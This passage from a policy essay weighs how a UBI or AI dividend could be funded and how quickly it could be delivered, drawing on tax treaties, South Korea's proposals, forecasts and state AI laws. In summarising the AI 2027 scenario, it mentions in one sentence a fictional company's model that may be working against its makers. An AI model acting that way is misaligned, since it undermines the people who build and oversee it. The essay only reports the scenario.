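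Saunders's deeper worry is that the companies are offering a gift, which he argues the powerful can withdraw more easily than something they were forced to give. Workers, by contrast, won much of the New Deal through strikes and votes. He raises the best objection himself: Bismarck introduced Germany's social insurance from above, and it lasted. He answers that Bismarck could bind employers because he was not one of them, whereas AI executives are helping to design the rules that would bind their own companies. OpenAI's decision to abandon its profit caps supports his argument.

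Politicians were also responding to a crisis that had not yet arrived. US unemployment was 4.3% at the time, and Saunders notes that wages were stable. Few voters needed a transfer yet, so nobody had to choose between a large one and a small one.

### Whether the window closes

Alex Bores says an AI dividend is urgent because the chance to pass one will disappear after mass job losses and the concentration of wealth, Axios reports in *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth*. Huang and Manning agree, and expect owners to use their new wealth to rewrite tax rules.

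Concentrated wealth has not always prevented redistribution. American fortunes were extremely concentrated in 1929, yet the top income tax rate rose from 24% that year to 63% in 1932 and 79% in 1936, because the government needed revenue and the Depression had discredited the rich. The Depression also helped to pass Social Security, so large job losses might make a UBI easier to pass.

But employers in the 1930s still needed workers. In the winter of 1936–37, strikers occupied General Motors factories for 44 days and forced the company to recognise their union. No country has yet had a rich elite that could do without other people's labour, so we cannot use history to settle the part of Bores's claim that depends on such an elite.

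The window for redistribution could therefore widen before it closed, and would probably be widest after layoffs had become obvious but while employers, tax offices and armies still relied on people. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, nearly nine in ten workers still have jobs in 2030. Drago and Laine expect robots to arrive later than software that can do office work, which would keep many manual workers hard to replace for some time.

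The workers with leverage in those years might not be the ones who need a transfer. Office and professional workers lose heavily in that scenario, while other workers' wages rise. The electricians, nurses and drivers who could still stop the economy would be doing well, and they might not strike to win a UBI for former accountants, who would then have to rely on their votes.

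## Reaching people in countries without AI companies

Accountants in Manila or Nairobi who lose their jobs to AI cannot vote for the politicians who tax American AI companies, as American accountants can. Most AI profits go to companies in the United States and China, and some go to chip makers in places such as Taiwan and South Korea. AI can replace office workers anywhere with an internet connection, but a government can generally tax only what people own, earn or buy on its own territory.

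Helping the poorest people would cost much less than an American UBI. About 800 million people live on less than $3 a day. Giving each of them another dollar a day would cost about $290 billion a year, slightly more than Nvidia would earn in a year at its latest quarterly rate. But no government or institution has the power to collect that money and send it to them.

### What a national tax can reach

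Growiec and colleagues include foreign ownership in their equation for residents' income. After tax, residents' income from capital is:

(1 − τ) × (1 − ζ) × all income from capital in the country

Here τ (tau) is the tax rate and ζ (zeta) is the share of capital that foreigners own. Income from AI has its own tax rate and foreign share. The equation describes what residents receive, so using it to estimate tax revenue also requires assuming that the government cannot tax foreign owners at all.

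A hypothetical country produces $100 billion a year, of which workers earn $40 billion, owners of capital $45 billion and owners of AI $15 billion. Its government taxes capital and AI income at 30% and needs $10 billion for a UBI.

| Foreign share of capital | Foreign share of AI | Capital and AI income that residents own | Revenue at 30% | Tax rate needed to raise $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
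| 0% | 0% | $60 billion | $18 billion | 17% |
| 20% | 90% | $37.5 billion | $11.3 billion | 27% |
| 60% | 100% | $18 billion | $5.4 billion | 56% |

In the last row, residents' total income before tax is only $58 billion. Inequality inside the country may fall as foreign ownership rises, because some of the richest owners now live elsewhere, but this does not make any resident better off.

The assumption is too pessimistic for physical capital. Most governments tax foreign-owned factories and could tax foreign-owned data centres too. If all the capital in the last row were in the country and the government taxed it at 30%, it would collect $13.5 billion. An AI company that sells its services from abroad, with no office or staff in the country, is much harder to tax.

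### Simulations of countries that automate late

Countries without AI companies could also lose investment. *Simulating Endogenous Global Automation* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, 2021) divides the world into 17 regions whose companies choose between an older production method and a newer one that uses more machines. The newer method is more profitable where wages are high and capital is cheap, so rich regions tend to adopt it first and then attract investment that would otherwise have gone to poorer regions.

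If automation continues at the pace of recent decades, Western Europe's output in 2050 would be 12.9% higher than without it. Mexico's would be 3.6% lower, largely because it would have 9.2% less capital. India, Brazil and sub-Saharan Africa would also be worse off. Forcing Indian companies to automate from 2067 would raise India's output by up to 1.5%, but it would cut the lifetime welfare of young low-skilled workers by 11% to 20%.

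In *Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI*, Benzell and Ye (2024) model a tenfold speedup in automation. US output in 2050 is more than 70% higher than in their baseline, while world output hardly changes. In the model, China does not adopt the most advanced technology until 2046, which looks doubtful because it already installs more than half of the world's new industrial robots. The model also assumes that automation requires machines inside the country. But Mexican companies could automate office work much sooner by renting AI from American data centres, though their payments would go abroad.

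Both papers test a UBI only for the United States. In the 2024 simulations, a $5,000 UBI paid for by a value added tax or a progressive income tax helps the bottom 76% of earners but lowers output by 2% to 3% by 2050. If the United States alone raises corporate taxes to pay for it, companies leave and every group is worse off. Benzell and Ye's UBC, a subsidy for young workers' savings, helps low-skilled people born between 1980 and 2009 but lowers output by 5% by 2100. They expect a UBC to work better if every country adopts one.

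A late-adopting country would probably find a UBI harder to fund, because it would be losing investment even before it raised taxes. Benzell and Ye say that in more extreme scenarios, Mexico and sub-Saharan Africa cannot afford even the welfare payments they already plan. Much later, world growth is so fast that governments collect more tax than they need, but that would not help people who lost their wages decades earlier.

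### Thirteen years of tax negotiations

Governments have tried several times to share money or scarce goods across borders.

| Effort | Start | First result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global minimum tax | Talks from 2013, deal in 2021 | 2024 | US groups exempt from key parts since January 2026 |
| Moving taxing rights to customers' countries | Talks from 2013, deal in 2021 | None | Stalled |
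| Climate finance of $100 billion a year | Promise in 2009, for 2020 | $83 billion in 2020 | Met in 2022 |
| COVAX vaccine sharing | April 2020 | February 2021 | Two billion doses took until 2023, two years late |
| IMF reserves | Proposal in March 2020 | August 2021 | $650 billion, mostly to richer countries |
| Aid of 0.7% of national income | UN target in 1970 | A few countries | 0.33% on average in 2024 |

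In 2013 the OECD began a project to stop multinational companies from moving profits to places with low taxes. In 2021 more than 135 countries agreed on a two-part deal (Bajpai 2026, *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained*). Pillar One would let countries tax some of the profits that the largest companies make from customers there. Pillar Two set a minimum tax of 15% on large companies' profits.

More than 65 countries have begun to implement the minimum tax, according to the Atlantic Council. If a company pays less than 15% on its profits in some country, that country can collect the difference. If it doesn't, the country where the parent company is based can. If neither does, other countries where the group operates can collect it under the Undertaxed Profits Rule.

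The Undertaxed Profits Rule could have given countries without AI companies a claim on undertaxed American profits. In 2025 the US Congress considered higher taxes on investors from countries that applied it. The G7 group of large rich economies agreed in June to exempt US companies, and Congress dropped the plan. On 5 January 2026, the OECD announced that 147 countries and jurisdictions had agreed on a package. It excludes US-based groups from both the parent-country rule and the Undertaxed Profits Rule, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The accounting network RSM notes that only the United States qualified for this exclusion at the time.

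Other countries can still top up the tax on profits that American companies book there to the global minimum. In *The OECD’s “Side-by-Side” System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, Milin and Georges prefer this to losing the minimum tax altogether. But an AI company may book very little profit in Kenya or Peru. Even the full Undertaxed Profits Rule would have given such countries little, because it divided the revenue according to where a company had staff and equipment.

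Pillar One would have suited these countries better because it would have let them tax companies based on where they make sales. It covered companies with revenue above €20 billion and a profit margin above 10%, according to the Tax Foundation. It would have reached Nvidia, but not OpenAI or Anthropic while they lose money. VATupdate (2023) reported that it would shift the right to tax about $200 billion of profits and raise $17 billion to $32 billion a year worldwide. That is only $2 to $4 per person a year.

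Negotiators published a draft treaty in October 2023 but missed their June 2024 deadline for finishing it. The treaty could not take effect without the United States, because so many of the companies it covered are based there. In May 2026 Kenneth Kies, the US Treasury's assistant secretary for tax policy, called the plan "dead", according to Bloomberg Law's *US Has No Timetable for New Plan on Digital Taxes, Treasury Says* (2026).

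African countries, led by Nigeria, have moved the argument to the United Nations, where poorer countries have the most votes. Eurodad's *UN Tax Convention negotiations* (2026) reports that negotiators there have drafted three binding agreements. One would cover taxes on cross-border services, including digital ones. The negotiators were meeting in Nairobi in early December 2026, and the final texts are due in September 2027. The United States has said it will reject the result. Bloomberg Government's commentary *UN Digital Tax Talks Are Unlikely to Succeed Where OECD Failed* argues that any such deal faces a basic obstacle because it has to reduce one country's tax base to enlarge another's.

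Bajpai cites estimates that, under the existing tax system, tax abuse by companies and wealthy individuals costs lower-income countries $47 billion a year, equal to 49% of their public health budgets.

### Climate money, vaccines and emergency reserves

At the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit, rich countries promised poorer ones $100 billion a year by 2020. By the OECD's count, they reached $83 billion in 2020 and passed the target in 2022, with $116 billion. Even then, more than two thirds of the public money was loans. The promise did not say how much each rich country owed, so no single government was clearly responsible for the shortfall.

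COVID-19 vaccine sharing started faster. International health organisations set up COVAX in 2020 to buy vaccines for countries that could not compete for them, and its first delivery reached Ghana 11 weeks after Britain began vaccinating. But rich countries had already reserved most of the early supply, and India, home to COVAX's main supplier, halted exports in spring 2021 when infections surged there. By the end of that year, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. In October 2020, India and South Africa had asked the World Trade Organization to suspend vaccine patents, and it agreed to a limited version 20 months later.

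The exception was the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble. It can create special drawing rights, which are reserves that governments can exchange for dollars or other currencies. The United States can veto a new issue, and opposed one in the spring of 2020. After a new administration changed that position in February 2021, the IMF's members approved $650 billion on 2 August and received it three weeks later.

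The IMF could act quickly because every member already had an account, a fixed formula divided the money, and no country had to give anything up. The US Treasury could also support an issue of that size without approval from Congress. The formula is based mostly on the size of each economy, so the United States received about $113 billion and the whole of Africa about $33 billion. The reserves went to governments, which pay interest if they use them. An AI dividend for poor countries could use the same accounts, but it would need a source of funding.

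Rich countries have recently been giving less aid. The total fell by about 7% after inflation in 2024. In 2025 the United States closed its aid agency after cancelling more than 80% of its programmes, and Britain decided to cut aid from 0.5% of national income to 0.3% by 2027 to pay for defence. Both governments decided on these cuts before AI had much effect on their tax revenue. If that revenue shrank, aid would probably be among the first things they cut.

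### Taxing AI sales and buying foreign shares

A country can tax AI where customers use it, without other countries' agreement. Many governments already charge value added tax on digital services from abroad. Some also have a digital services tax, a charge on the revenue of large technology companies. If customers in a country of 50 million people accounted for 2% of the $108 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic take in each year, a 3% digital services tax would raise about $65 million, or $1.30 per resident. Tax revenue would grow as people used more AI, though falling prices would offset some of the growth.

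The United States objects to digital services taxes because they fall mostly on American companies. In June 2025 Canada cancelled its tax the day before the first payment was due, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. In March 2026 a Treasury official repeated that the United States would act against countries that impose such taxes (EY, 2026). A value added tax gives the United States less reason to retaliate because it treats domestic and foreign sellers alike. But businesses can usually reclaim the tax on what they buy, so it would not tax most of the AI that replaces workers.

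A national fund could instead buy shares in foreign AI companies, as Norway's does. The United States generally exempts foreign governments from tax on dividends from American shares, so in that respect a fund is better placed than a tax office. But the plan that Congress dropped in 2025 would have ended that exemption for some countries, and Congress could revive the idea.

Cost is the bigger obstacle. A fund paying each resident $1,000 a year at a 5% payout would need $20,000 per person, which is ten years of national income in a country that produces $2,000 per person a year. The poorest countries cannot save on that scale, and borrowing to buy AI shares could ruin them if prices fell.

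When Brazil chaired the G20 group of large economies in 2024, it proposed a different source of money: a tax requiring the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires to pay at least 2% of their wealth each year. The economist Gabriel Zucman estimated that this would raise $200 billion to $250 billion a year. The tax would apply to the founders of AI companies, but their home countries would collect most of what they paid. G20 leaders agreed to cooperate on taxing the very rich but set no rate.

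### Company gifts and cheap access

Donations are the only route that needs no agreement between governments. A Windfall Clause payment shared among everyone alive would be small, but a donor can choose to help only the poorest. If the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and its fund sold all their shares at the values given earlier, they could give 800 million people about $440 each, enough for the extra dollar a day for 14 months.

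Charities have shown that they can deliver cash to people in poor countries. Since 2018 GiveDirectly has sent people in 44 Kenyan villages about 75 cents a day by mobile phone, in an experiment designed to last 12 years. Given the causes many of Anthropic's staff favour, donors may be more likely to give AI money to people in poor countries than to laid-off workers in rich ones.

AI companies can also share the technology itself. In November 2025, OpenAI began offering Indian users a free year of a paid version of ChatGPT. Cheap tutoring, translation or medical advice could be very valuable to someone who cannot afford a teacher or doctor. But it would not cover their rent, and as AI took over paid work, people would have fewer ways to earn money with a chatbot's help. Free software also would not give poor countries a share of the income from chips and robots, which Growiec and colleagues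 expect to make up nearly all income under full automation.

### South Korea's citizen dividend

South Korea's government has gone further than most in discussing how to share AI income. On 12 May 2026 Kim Yong-beom, the president's policy chief, suggested on Facebook that citizens should receive a dividend from taxes on AI profits. The main share index fell by as much as 5.1% that day, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Korea Roils Market by Floating ‘Citizen Dividend’ From AI* (2026). It recovered somewhat after he explained that the money would come from extra revenue from existing taxes. He modelled the idea on Norway's fund, and the president's office called it his personal view (AsiaNews' *Govt policy chief calls for AI profit sharing*).

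A month later, President Lee Jae Myung told *The Economist* that part of the excess profits from AI should go to the public, perhaps through something like a basic income, as Park (2026) reported in Segye Ilbo. But the "future response fund" he announced in July was for new industries and policies for young people (The Korea Times' *Lee says will create 'future response' fund using extra tax revenue*, 2026). By August, the idea of cash for every citizen had become a plan to help young people find jobs, buy homes and start families, and to invest in AI (Business Standard's *South Korea plans chip windfall fund to back youth, AI investment*, 2026).

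South Korea's government planned to give all 51 million residents a free chatbot, running on Korean models and with no usage limits, from December 2026 (Kim, 2026, *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI*). A separate fund of state and private money will invest more than 10 trillion won ($7.55 billion) in AI-related industries in 2027 (The Korea Herald, 2026, *Public Growth Fund to invest over W10tr in key AI-related sectors*). Distributed as cash, that would be about $150 per resident.

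South Korea can consider such plans because it already taxes Samsung and SK Hynix, two of the world's largest makers of memory chips for AI. The Philippines, where many people work in call centres and back offices for foreign companies, has no AI company of that size to tax.

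## Scenario dates compared with the record

In 2026, South Korea's government took three months to turn a proposed cash dividend from AI into a plan for investment and youth programmes. In optimistic accounts of the AI economy, governments respond to job losses with generous payments at least as quickly. Four of these accounts come from people who forecast AI or run companies that build it.

### What four accounts assume

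The "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, gives the most complete timetable. In October 2027 a whistleblower reveals that the best model at OpenBrain, a fictional company, may be working against its makers. By then AI does a quarter of the remote-work jobs that existed in 2024, and US unemployment has risen by a percentage point in a year. A committee votes to slow the company down, and Congress soon passes a few payments for displaced workers, similar to those made during the pandemic.

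In May 2028 both parties promise a basic income to anyone who loses a job. By October the economy and tax revenue are growing extremely fast, and copies of a superhuman AI inside the government manage the job losses so well that people are happy to be replaced. In 2029 some people collect a generous basic income and others have makeshift government jobs. The basic income therefore starts 8 to 19 months after the promise.

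The first payments are the least plausible part of the scenario. The pandemic cheques went to nearly everyone whose details the tax office held, but payments for displaced workers would have to go through something like the unemployment system, which performed much worse. A one-point rise in unemployment would also put little pressure on Congress to act. In July 2024 American unemployment was almost a point above its low of the year before, and Congress sent no cheques.

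Sam Altman's 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*, proposed an American Equity Fund. Large companies would pay 2.5% of their market value each year in shares, landowners would pay 2.5% of their land's value in cash, and every adult would receive an equal part. Altman calculated that if company and land values doubled over ten years, each adult would get about $13,500 a year. Five of the ten years have passed without a fund. In April 2026, a paper from his company proposed one again, this time with money from AI companies (Small, 2026, *Sam Altman Says AI Will Soon Cause Widespread Job Loss*).

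In April 2026 Elon Musk called for "universal HIGH INCOME" through federal cheques, according to The Washington Times (2026), and predicted that AI and robots would produce so many goods that the cheques would not cause inflation. He gave no amount or date. Fortune (2026) had reported in February that he had said little about what such an income would look like.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is the only one of the four to make slow government his main subject. In his June 2026 essay, he warns that AI could go from a toy to what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the several years Congress can take to act. He would start by helping people stay in work, and add long-term income support only if AI permanently reduced demand for workers.

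| Account | When the money arrives | How much | Who pays | Why the government acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Emergency payments in late 2027, basic income by 2029 | No figure | AI companies, through taxes or nationalisation | Public anger, an election and advice from superhuman AI |
| Altman, 2021 | About 2031 for the full amount | $13,500 a year per adult | Large companies and landowners | A wish to give everyone a stake in growth |
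| Musk, 2026 | No date | No figure | The federal government, apparently by creating money | Unemployment |
| Amodei, 2026 | After job losses prove large and lasting | No figure | AI companies, or people with capital gains | Public worry and a coalition across parties |

Only Altman gave an amount, and his forecast depended least on AI because he assumed company values would grow as they had over the previous century.

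### Objections and the forecasters' own caveats

Some readers who admire *AI 2027* object that its happier ending needs a series of lucky breaks. The AI Futures Project largely agrees. Its members first wrote the ending in which AI kills nearly everyone, because that seemed most plausible to them, and then looked for the most likely way for humans to stay in control from the same starting point. An appendix describes the result as muddling through with "luck, rude awakenings, pivots" and virtuous people winning power struggles. The project's members also say that AI could improve up to five times faster or slower than in their story.

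The basic income in *AI 2027* is less secure than it looks. A committee of officials and executives controls the superhuman AI, and another appendix leaves open whether they would ever give up that power. If they kept it, they could stop the payments. The scenario compares the United States in 2029 to a poor country with giant oil fields, and cites Drago and Laine's work on the "intelligence curse".

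AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI far better than people at everything) from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* calls it a wish list. Even with the delay, only 8% of Americans in the scenario have paid work by the mid-2030s, so a successful slowdown would still leave less than a decade to replace most wages.

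In *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*, published on his website, the basic-income scholar Karl Widerquist calls Musk's claim about inflation possible but naïve and "wishful thinking". A $12,000 UBI paid with new money would add about 10% to total spending, so output would have to rise by roughly 10% to keep prices level. If the cheques only replaced wages that people had stopped earning, total spending might hardly rise and Musk could be right. But cheques large enough to count as a "high" income would have to come after robots had raised output.

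### Two calendars for AI

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thinks it could happen as early as 2027. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. He changed his mind mostly because AI began solving famous mathematical problems. He thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI does best, since both have many well-defined problems and quick ways to check an answer.

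Two weeks later Patel hosted a discussion between Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, which he published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether AI can keep improving itself with a fixed supply of chips and data. Erdil sees about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%.

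The two dates are for different events. AI could match every expert in 2030 while most people still had jobs, because employers take time to reorganise and robots may lag behind software. So Patel's date is roughly when large losses of office work could begin, and Erdil's is when the losses would be almost complete.

Forecasts also change quickly. Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo and his co-authors had delayed their forecast for superintelligence to 2034, but by November 2026 he expected it in 2027. A legislature that waited for forecasters to settle on a date would probably not act before layoffs began. This is a good reason to prefer a law triggered by job statistics over one with a fixed starting year.

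### How long each route takes

The table shows how long each of the three routes to a first payment on record took, divided into the time to notice the need, to decide and to pay.

| Route | Noticing | Deciding | Paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing payment system with a trigger | About 3 to 10 months, with a threshold like that of Extended Benefits | None | Days or weeks |
| Emergency law | Days in 2020, because governments had closed workplaces themselves | 5 to 15 days | One week to about a month |
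| New permanent programme | Often years, and nearly five after the 1929 crash | 14 months for Social Security once Roosevelt had committed to it, or a median of 20 years from the first serious proposal | Median of 18 months, and between 5 months and 4½ years for pensions |

The trigger takes three months if unemployment jumps at once, and ten months if it rises by a quarter of a percentage point each month.

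If the Congress that meets in January 2027 began work on a permanent UBI immediately and matched the pace of Social Security, it would pass a law in March 2028. With the median wait, the first payments would go out in September 2029, just in time for Patel's date. If supporters had to wait for a new president in January 2029, the first payments would go out in September 2031.

Erdil's timeline allows for a much slower process, but the usual one might still be too slow. If the law came 20 years after Altman's 2021 essay, it would pass in 2041 and the first payment would arrive in late 2042, after full automation. Supporters could fairly reply that basic income is much older than that essay, and that the law could be drafted long before there are enough votes to pass it. The wait would then depend on politics, and the median from nine old programmes would be a poor guide to its length.

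### What a month of delay costs

If 10 million workers each lose $5,000 a month, every month without help costs them $50 billion:

lost income = workers × monthly pay × months of delay

A 2-month delay costs workers $100 billion, or $10,000 each. An 18-month delay costs them $900 billion, or $90,000 each. The $900 billion is a little more than the United States spent on all three rounds of pandemic cheques. Both totals depend heavily on the assumptions.

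| Assumption | 2 months | 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million workers lose $5,000 a month, all at once | $100 billion | $900 billion |
| 13 million workers instead | $130 billion | $1.17 trillion |
| 10 million jobs disappear evenly over 18 months | $6 billion | $450 billion |
| 5% of those still out of work find an equally good job each month | $98 billion | $603 billion |
| Unemployment benefits replace 40% of pay for six months | $60 billion | $780 billion |

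If the unemployment rate rose from 4.3% to the 11.9% in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, about 13 million more people would be unemployed. The gradual case matters most, because AI would probably replace workers over many months. When job losses build slowly, delay does little harm at first, but the losses are also harder to notice, so the delay would probably be longer.

A government could repay lost income later in a lump sum, but that would not undo an eviction or a forced house sale. Many households would fall behind on bills within weeks.

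The size of the payment matters as much as its date. A $1,000-a-month UBI would replace a fifth of a $5,000 monthly wage, so the 10 million people who had lost their jobs would still be short $40 billion a month. Within two years, that shortfall would add up to more than the $900 billion lost during an 18-month delay. The UBI would cost $270 billion a month, of which only $10 billion would go to those 10 million people.

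Cutting the delay from 18 months to 2 saves the workers $800 billion. Starting a UBI for every adult on a false alarm would cost the government about that much in three months, though the money would go to people who could use it.

*A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future* makes a cautious proposal that builds on Altman's idea of a tax on company shares. An index of job disruption would trigger the tax, but only in a crisis on the scale of the Great Depression, when about a quarter of American workers were unemployed. Even the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues would probably not trigger it by 2030.

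### What could make the future faster

Staff could use AI for much of the administrative work, such as writing payment software, matching records and answering applicants' questions. In *AI 2027*, AI manages the whole transition. The tax office took 126 days to build monthly child payments in 2021 without that help. If AI cut the median wait after a law passes from 18 months to four, the workers in the first row of the table would lose $700 billion less.

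But paperwork explains only part of the historical delays. Workers paid into Social Security for years before it paid pensions, and better software would not have shortened that period. Nixon's guaranteed income lacked the votes in the Senate, and AI could not have changed that unless legislators took its advice as readily as they do in *AI 2027*.

Rapid growth would help pay for a UBI, and Amodei expects it to create the tax base for shared prosperity. The federal government collects about 16% of GDP. If that share held and all the extra revenue went to a $12,000 UBI, the economy would have to be 62% larger than today to fund it. That would take about five years at 10% annual growth and a little over two at 25%. Funding the UBI within the two-year limit would therefore require growth of more than 25% a year, which is faster than any in modern American history.

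Most of these accounts rely on public alarm to prompt action. Amodei thinks the backlash against AI has made policymakers "unusually open" to acting early. So far the backlash has produced many ideas and little agreement. Brookings describes the proposals that came out of public anxiety and election-year competition as "a soup, not a plan". In July 2026 Partnership on AI and the Windfall Trust brought 46 people from AI companies, unions, civil society and international organisations to Washington to find steps that made sense under two very different AI futures. They found some common ground on using taxes to share AI's wealth but disagreed sharply about financing.

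Alarm about AI can also push governments towards restricting it rather than making payments. In *AI 2027*, most voters in March 2028 want AI to stop. If Congress responded by restricting AI, it would protect some wages directly, which might be better for workers, but it would be working on that law instead of one that provides payments.

Companies are paying for some of the preparation. In June 2026, Anthropic committed an initial $200 million to research on AI's effects on jobs and the economy, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI’s impact on work* (2026) recommends preparing institutions before disruption comes. Research could help governments notice large losses sooner, if they use it.

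### What could make the future slower

Disputes about what is causing job losses, which hardly arose in 2020, would slow a response to gradual layoffs. Such disputes appear in *AI 2027*, where economists are still split on AI's effects when it is doing a quarter of the old remote-work jobs.

Tax revenue might fall while the argument went on, because most of it comes from taxes on work. In *AI 2027*, tax revenue rises as quickly as GDP, which could happen only if the government had already shifted its taxes from wages to AI companies. In *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, written for the research organisation RAND, Price and Suresh recommend planning income support in case displaced workers do not find new jobs, but warn that this support would worsen the government's finances without a robust source of funding.

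Lawsuits would probably delay the taxes more than the payments. The Supreme Court upheld Social Security in May 1937, 21 months after Roosevelt signed it and well before the first monthly pension. A challenge to a new kind of tax on AI companies could take much longer, as the challenge to the 2017 tax on foreign profits did. Congress could borrow to pay people in the meantime. Payments can also be challenged in court, as Alaska's first dividend was.

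### How fast states have legislated on AI

State AI safety laws are the best available evidence of how quickly American legislators act on AI itself. Three of them require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

In California, Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025. Governor Newsom signed it that September, and it took effect in January 2026, a year after its introduction. But Newsom had vetoed Wiener's stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Counting from that bill's introduction in February 2024, California took 23 months to put a law into effect.

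New York legislators introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025 and passed it in June. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes. According to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the trade publication The Paypers, it takes effect on 1 January 2027, which is 22 months after it was introduced. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. That law also takes effect in 2027, but the annual audits it requires do not begin until 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

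States took one to two years to pass safety laws that require documents from a handful of companies. These laws cost taxpayers almost nothing, make no payments to anyone, and had the support of at least one large AI company, Anthropic. A tax to fund replacement wages would have far more opponents. Supporters of redistribution can reply that safety laws address a danger most voters have not felt, and that legislators would move faster for millions of people who had lost their pay.

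While the states were legislating, the share of Anthropic's AI research and development work led by its model Claude rose from under 1% in February 2026 to more than 26% in August, according to company figures cited in Patel's November essay. The wait between the governor's signature on the Illinois law and the day it takes effect is also about six months.
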